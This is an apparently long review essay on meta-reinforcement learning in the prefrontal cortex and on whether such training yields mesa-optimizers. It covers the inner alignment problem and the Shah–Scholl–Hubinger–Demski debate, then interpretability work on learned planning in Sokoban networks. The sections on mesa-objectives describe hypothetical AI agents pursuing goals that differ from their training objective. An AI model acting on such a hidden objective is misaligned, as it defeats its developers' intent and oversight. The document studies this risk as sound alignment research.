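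These results fit the theory well, because long training changed how prefrontal activity responds to reward. But Sun and colleagues did not interfere with the neurons, and they note that they did not directly probe synaptic mechanisms. Another region could have learned the rule and sent the resulting expectations to the medial prefrontal cortex, and the recordings would look much the same. To show that the new activity pattern produces the new strategy, researchers would have to alter the pattern and see whether the strategy changes.

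People also seem to learn on two timescales. In their 2018 simulation of changing odds, Wang and colleagues had to assume that people arrive with suitable experience of stable and unstable situations. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026) gave participants that experience through a game. Participants dropped a cage to catch crabs at six locations around an island. At some locations, the crabs appeared close to a fixed point, so it was better to move the cage most of the way toward the last crabs. At others, the crabs were widely scattered, and a smaller move was better.

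The first drop on each visit was always in the centre of the screen, and the first error had the same distribution at every location, so any difference in how far people then moved the cage had to come from earlier visits. Among 50 participants, the learning rate after the first drop was higher at the low-noise locations than at the high-noise ones, by about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual differences. In a second experiment with 53 participants, the difference was about 0.5 standard deviations, and it grew over the session. Learning rates also fell within each visit, as people became surer of where the crabs were.

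The second experiment took place in a brain scanner. While participants were arriving at a location, activity patterns in the central orbitofrontal cortex reflected the best learning rate for that location, more strongly in the second half of the session. The patterns might instead represent the noise at each location, which determines the best rate. Simoens and colleagues say that their study could not establish where either the fast or the slow learning takes place. The study shows that people learn in both ways, which the theory requires, but other theories could also explain this.

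### A candidate for the inner algorithm

Even if training does build an inner algorithm in the prefrontal cortex, the 2018 theory does not specify how neurons carry it out. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose a mechanism for planning, which they call a spacetime attractor. Separate groups of neurons represent where the animal will be now, after one move, after two moves, and so on. Neurons excite each other if their places can follow one another on a path, and inhibit each other if they stand for different places at the same moment. The network settles into a state that satisfies

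r(δ, i) ∝ exp[βR(δ, i)] × [Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ r(δ − 1, j)] × [Σₖ Aₖᵢ r(δ + 1, k)].

Here r(δ, i) is the activity of the neurons that represent being at place i after δ moves, R is the reward available there at that time, and β sets the weight given to reward. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the animal can move from place j to place i and 0 otherwise. The first factor favours rewarding places. The other two favour places that the animal can reach from a likely position one move earlier and that lead to a likely position one move later. Together, the three factors make the activity settle on a connected path with high reward, so the network does not have to test routes one by one.

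The group then trained ordinary recurrent networks on a grid where rewards varied with place and time, and the networks developed the same kind of solution. The connections between their representations of successive moves matched the map of the grid with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for control maps. Networks trained with different walls on every trial could plan in new mazes with their weights fixed, because information about the walls suppressed the blocked moves.

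This account is compatible with meta-reinforcement learning, and Jensen and colleagues present it as a mechanism that such training can produce. But they trained their networks by supplying the correct actions, so their results do not support the claim that dopamine trains the prefrontal network. Networks trained on simpler tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, did not reliably develop the mechanism, so it may not appear in many standard laboratory tasks because they are too easy. Existing recordings cannot test the proposal, which predicts that stimulating the neurons that represent a given place three moves ahead should make the animal more likely to be there three moves later.

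### When silencing the prefrontal cortex helps

The theory makes the prefrontal cortex the source of fast, flexible learning, so silencing it should generally make animals less flexible, but in an experiment at Emory University it made mice more flexible. Emory News' *How mice learn to think out of the box* (2026) reports that Kai Lu, Robert Liu and colleagues had female mice search a T-shaped maze for a displaced pup. At first, the mice returned to the arm where they had last found one. A sound indicated the correct arm, and half of the 12 mice had learned to follow it by day four and all by day eight.

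When the researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, most mice took only two or three days to learn to use the sound. The mice went back to the old strategy after the researchers restored the region's activity. The region evidently helped maintain the habit, and the mice could learn the better strategy without its normal activity.

A defender of the theory could answer that how well an inner algorithm works depends on the experience that shaped it. The 2016 networks trained on mirrored bandits did worse on independent ones for this reason, and a mouse whose pups usually stay near where it last found them might have a similar problem. This explains why the prefrontal cortex would keep using a bad strategy, but not how the mice learned a new one while that region was silenced. That learning must have relied on other regions, and silencing the auditory cortex did impair it.

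Experiments on rats show that the effect depends on the task and the stage of training. *Stage-Dependent Effects of “Too Little and Too Much” Medial Prefrontal Activity* reports that inhibiting the medial prefrontal cortex impaired the first few reversals of a reward rule and made rats more likely to repeat a rewarded choice, while the Emory mice became less likely to repeat one. The two results need not conflict, because the rats had to reverse a rule they had learned in the laboratory, whereas the mice had to give up what the researchers regard as a default built up over evolution and experience.

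### Is dopamine the teacher?

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, tested what dopamine does in mice that had already mastered a version of the two-step task. The recordings match one part of the theory. After a reward in one of the two second-step states, the dopamine response to the other state was lower on the next trial, as though the mice knew that when one state is good the other is bad. The mice's choices were consistent with both planning and the latent-state strategy, which involves no planning, but the dopamine signals favoured the latent-state strategy.

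The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice on a quarter of trials. Activating them just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice. Activating them when the mice learned whether they would get a reward had no significant effect on the next choice, even though natural dopamine responses were largest then. The data were about 21 times more likely if the stimulation did nothing than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons in seven other mice had no effect either, with a ratio of about 16 for the same comparison. Both manipulations did change behaviour in separate control tests, so the light was working.

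The rewards themselves strongly influenced these trained mice's next choices, so this effect must not have depended on dopamine. This supports the claim that fast learning relies on neural activity, since it rules out the standard explanation, in which dopamine released by the reward changes synapses before the next choice. But it counts against the suggestion, which Wang and colleagues modelled in their optogenetic simulation, that dopamine also carries information about recent rewards to the inner algorithm. At least in this task, the algorithm seems to get that information another way, perhaps through the senses.

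Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their main results with a network whose recurrent part, representing the prefrontal cortex, learns by predicting what it will observe next rather than from dopamine. To predict rewards well, it has to keep track of which state is currently good. Dopamine trains only a second part, which represents the basal ganglia and learns which action to take given the prefrontal activity. In this model, extra dopamine strengthens the action the animal has just taken. Extra dopamine after the first choice therefore strengthens that choice, but at the outcome it strengthens the visit to the reward port, which has no bearing on whether to go left or right next time.

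The model keeps slow synaptic training and fast learning in prefrontal activity, but drops the claim that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex. The experiment cannot determine whether dopamine or the model's alternative training signal is responsible, because the mice had finished their slow training before the researchers manipulated dopamine. Hattori and colleagues intervened during training, but they manipulated synapses rather than dopamine. They chose the orbitofrontal cortex partly because it exchanges connections with the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine.

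Some evidence supports the prediction that dopamine neurons depend on the prefrontal cortex for information about the task. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* found that dopamine responses in mice reflect what the animals infer about a hidden situation from ambiguous cues, so this kind of signal also occurs outside the two-step task. Hattori and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Takahashi and colleagues linked the effect of expectation on dopamine firing to the orbitofrontal cortex. But expectations can also come from model-free learning. A stricter test would be to silence the prefrontal cortex during a two-step task and check whether a reward in one state still lowers the dopamine response to the other state.

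If disrupting dopamine during initial training prevented animals from developing model-based behaviour, as predicted, the result would not show whether dopamine trains the prefrontal network. Wang and colleagues would conclude that it does, but the model of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues predicts the same failure, because without dopamine the basal ganglia would never learn to act on the prefrontal cortex's information about the current state. Researchers would also need to record prefrontal activity. If it still tracked which state was good in animals trained without normal dopamine signals, something other than dopamine must have trained the prefrontal network.

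## Is the result evidence that training produces learned optimizers?

The DeepMind networks acquired a fast learning procedure that nobody had written, and this holds whatever trains the prefrontal cortex. Some alignment researchers worry that training could also produce an AI system with a goal of its own. Whether the networks are an early example of this depends on what happens inside them, which is harder to infer from their behaviour than it seems.

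### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer (the outer algorithm in meta-reinforcement learning) and its target the base objective. The trained model is the mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective.

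The definition of a learned optimizer concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well because its designer searched for a good design, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Similarly, a network can earn a high reward because training has given it responses that work well, even if the network itself does no searching.

A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective because training judges a model by its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines, assuming that the model acts optimally for its own objective:

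θ⋆ = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)],

where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the resulting policy, and E for an average over situations. Training picks the weights whose policy scores best on O_base. The mesa-objective, O_mesa, affects this choice only through the policy, so training cannot distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour.

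Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the problem of making the objective an agent learns match the one it was trained on.

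They also give a simple model of when training should favour mesa-optimizers. Suppose that training has a total amount of optimization P to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend f(x) of this on building a model that does an amount x of optimization for itself whenever it runs. The rest goes into tuning the model's habits and has to be shared among the situations, so each situation gets

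(P − f(x))/N + x.

In a made-up example, P is 1,000 and building a model with x = 10 uses 400 of it. With 10 situations, habits provide 100 per situation and the searching model provides 70. With 100 situations, habits provide 10 and the searching model provides 16. More varied tasks therefore favour search. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour it too, because a network that can store intermediate results can compute for longer.

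The 2016 experiments combined varied tasks with memory. Hubinger and colleagues write that *RL²* and the work of Wang and colleagues seem "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any existing research. They don't say that either network is a mesa-optimizer, and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### Was the result predictable?

In an interview, Botvinick said that an inner learning algorithm is bound to appear when reinforcement learning shapes a system's memory over a series of related tasks: "You can't stop it." In 2020, Adam Scholl took this remark and the 2018 paper as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce mesa-optimization. The researchers had not set out to build a second learning algorithm, and the conditions that produced one were very general.

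Botvinick's remark is too strong, since most training runs on the Harlow task did not reach top performance and the *Alchemy* agents learned little within an episode. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raises a more important objection, which applies even when training works perfectly. When the bandit changes with every episode, the best policy has to depend on the history, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. Anyone who had worked out the best policy would therefore have predicted that the network would explore at first and then settle on the better arm.

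Shah accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but he denied that this was evidence of internal search, because the same behaviour would appear with or without search. Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and this behaviour is about equally likely either way.

### Learning as conditioning on history

A simple calculation supports Shah's point. Suppose that an arm gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability, and that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). After h rewards in n pulls, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward on the next pull as

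m = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

The same number can be calculated step by step, without the full record. When a new result r arrives (1 for a reward, 0 for none), the estimate changes to

m + (r − m)/(n + 3),

where n is the number of pulls before the new one.

| Results so far | From the whole history | From the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 = 0.50 | |
| Reward | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 + 0.50/3 |
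| Reward, reward | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.67 + 0.33/4 |
| Reward, reward, no reward | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 − 0.75/5 |

The step-by-step version is the learning rule V ← V + α(r − V), with a learning rate α that falls from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5. So "the network conditions on its history" and "the network runs a learning algorithm" can describe the same computation.

To play well, an agent also has to decide when an uncertain arm is worth trying, but even this does not require search during play. For independent arms, an optimal player can count each arm's results, look up the matching Gittins index in a precomputed table, and pull the arm with the higher index, which is search only in the trivial sense of choosing the larger of two numbers.

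*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training leads to such a solution. In the simplest case, prediction, the trainers draw a reward probability that is hidden from the network, generate a sequence of results from it, and score the network's predictions. Among training sequences that begin with two rewards, the third result is a reward three times in four, because arms with a high reward probability are more likely to produce two rewards at the start. A network that learns to match these frequencies will predict a third reward with probability 0.75, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

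In general, the expected loss is

−Σ P(τ) log π(τ), summed over all possible sequences τ,

where P(τ) is how often a sequence occurs across the whole family of tasks and π(τ) is the probability that the network assigns to it. The loss is lowest when π equals P, and a network that has learned P makes the Bayesian prediction at every step.

Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts of heads and tails. Those counts are sufficient statistics for the task, meaning they contain everything about the past tosses that matters for predicting the next one.

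Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made the comparison more systematic in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. (Vladimir Mikulik had also co-written the paper that defined mesa-optimization.) They trained ten LSTM networks on each of 14 tasks with known optimal solutions: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

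The group then compared the agents' internal states by learning a mapping from one agent's states to the other's and checking whether the mapped states still produced the right outputs. The optimal agent could reproduce the network's computation very well, but the reverse did not always hold, probably because the network keeps unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they lead to the same state in the optimal agent, but the network may store them as different states.

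On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped closely onto the optimal agent's. An untrained recurrent network with many units tends to give each history its own pattern of activity, so it contains the information but can't use it. Similar states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too. Mikulik and colleagues point out that their result depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training finding it, and either condition can fail on harder tasks. *RL²* had already shown the second failure, on bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

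Nothing in these networks suggests a goal that differs from the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) shows that changing the training can change how an agent responds to uncertainty. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only its average return, but modified meta-training produced agents that were also sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge.

Inner learning may nevertheless occur even when designers don't deliberately mix tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that it can arise from a single long stream of data, because an agent with limited memory will keep returning to the same memory state, and the stretches of data between these returns work like separate tasks. They describe this as a safety concern because designers cannot easily control what the agent learns to learn. Their argument makes Scholl's conclusion more plausible for inner learning, but not for inner search.

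### Replies to the objection

Scholl replied that it is hard to see how the *RL²* agent could navigate mazes without something that counts as search. He also pointed to the tests of model-based behaviour. But in the two-step task, a fixed habit for each state of the world explains the network's choices about as well as planning does. The maze results suggest search more strongly, although an agent can also explore a maze by following learned rules and remembering where it has been.

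His argument from the brain does not depend on what the artificial networks were doing. The prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in human planning. If dopamine trains it as the 2018 theory says, then reinforcement learning has produced a system that searches in the one generally intelligent species we know. That would be a reason to expect the same from advanced AI. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the least secure part of the theory, that dopamine does the training. It also assumes that training built the machinery for search, but evolution may have supplied much of it.

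The brain analogy is also unclear because people disagree about which process is the outer optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* treats evolution as the base optimizer and the brain as the mesa-optimizer. Evolution favoured the spread of genes, but people want things like food and company, and some decide not to have children. In Scholl's version, dopamine is the outer optimizer and the prefrontal cortex the inner one.

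This matters for safety because evolution can correct a misaligned brain only over generations, whereas dopamine keeps sending signals throughout an animal's life. One critic therefore preferred to call the prefrontal cortex a "steered optimizer". Scholl noted that conflicts between the dopamine system and the prefrontal cortex rarely seem to end in disaster, and wondered why. Others answered that a misaligned system can look functional, so the absence of disasters is weak evidence of alignment.

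Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed with Shah on the main question. He thought the result was not really evidence about mesa-optimization because it was not new and revealed nothing about internal structure. This is compatible with his paper's statement that such work came closest to producing mesa-optimizers, since work can come close without demonstrating success. Hubinger did think inner learning was to be expected, because the outer algorithm can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it. The model therefore has to do any reasoning needed to choose the action well.

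Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, tried to separate the different things people meant by mesa-optimization. One distinction is between search and control. A searching system compares possible actions or plans before committing to one. A controller works more like a thermostat, responding to each situation with a rule that tends to push things in the right direction. The bandit results are consistent with control. But Demski warned against treating control as harmless, because a good enough learning algorithm could still adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody foresaw.

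Demski also distinguishes learning a task from locating a task that the system can already do. For example, a system that predicts the weather in a place where rain usually lasts for several days will predict rain better after one rainy day, but it has only recognised a familiar pattern. Demski thought that the language model GPT-3 might be doing the same when it solved arithmetic problems after seeing a few examples. It could probably do some arithmetic already, and the examples showed it which task to do.

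In the Bayesian account, this difference is one of degree. A network trained on two possible bandits only has to identify which one it faces, and the wider the range of possibilities, the more its inference looks like learning from scratch. Shah also saw a continuous spectrum. Demski at first called the emergence of inner learning significant evidence for mesa-optimization, but after the discussion he considered it only a small amount of evidence. Even so, thinking the issue through left him more worried about inner alignment.

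The original inference still fails under a looser definition of mesa-optimizer. If any system that adapts quickly counts, then practically every generally intelligent system will be one, and the bandit experiments hardly change the probability that training produces them. Under a stricter definition that counts only internal search, researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it qualifies.

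### Learning inside language models

Some of the clearest evidence of inner learning comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features closely matched temporal-difference errors, the same kind of reward prediction error that the standard theory attributes to dopamine. Altering the features confirmed that the model used them to compute the errors and the values of actions.

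Llama's developers had trained the model only to predict the next piece of text, so training doesn't have to use reinforcement learning to produce an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiment is direct evidence of learning in the activations. It is not evidence of search, because an algorithm can learn from prediction errors without comparing plans. It is also not evidence that the model has its own objective, because the rewards came from the tasks in the prompt.

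Other researchers have looked for gradient descent, the method that trainers use to adjust weights, inside the activations of transformers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, proposed that this is how transformers learn from examples in their input. The basic idea is easiest to see with a linear model, which predicts y from x as w·x. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error over some examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) changes the prediction for a new input x to

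η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where η is the step size. This is a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by how closely its example matches the new input. A simplified attention layer computes sums of exactly this form, so it can perform the step without changing any of the transformer's weights.

Von Oswald and colleagues titled a 2023 follow-up *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*. The term has some basis, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameter values. But the running estimate in the bandit example would then qualify too, because m + (r − m)/(n + 3) is a step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(r − m)². Meeting a definition that includes a running average is little evidence about whether a system makes plans or has goals. Repeated steps look more like a search, since each one improves on the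 last candidate. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) studies this case. Even with repeated steps, the inner objective is to fit the examples in the input, which is also what the training rewards.

### Search inside game-playing networks

The best evidence of learned search comes from studies of DRC, a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban well through model-free reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. DRC's memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and the network updates this memory several times before each move.

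Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a network plans. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's activity which way it would later push a box from each square. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board, and their combined predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

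The researchers then edited the plans in levels designed with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They changed its activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the way to start. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the routes were for the player and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases, so the represented plans help to cause the moves.

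In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network contained a plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute. They showed that training rewards this behavior.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the search to individual weights. Certain sets of units, which they call path channels, each represent a direction of movement. Activity in a channel at a square means that a box or the player will move in that direction from there. Small patterns of weights extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last steps so that an alternative can form. When routes conflict,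 the more active one suppresses the other.

To check this account, the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information between moves, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The main findings held in four other networks trained from different random starts. However, 21 of the 96 channels remained hard to interpret.

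These networks come much closer to the 2019 definition than the bandit players do. They build routes, discard bad ones and choose between alternatives, though nobody programmed them to. But during a level they work out a plan rather than learn a new task, because Sokoban's rules never change and the whole board is visible.

It is less clear whether these networks have an objective of their own. The activity representing a route works somewhat like a score, since it helps determine which route the network keeps, but that does not amount to an explicit objective separate from the habits that training instilled. If the network does represent a goal, success on ordinary levels cannot show whether that goal differs from the one its trainers intended, because they also rewarded getting boxes onto targets.

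DRC's grid-shaped memory and repeated updates also suit this kind of puzzle unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC network playing a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.
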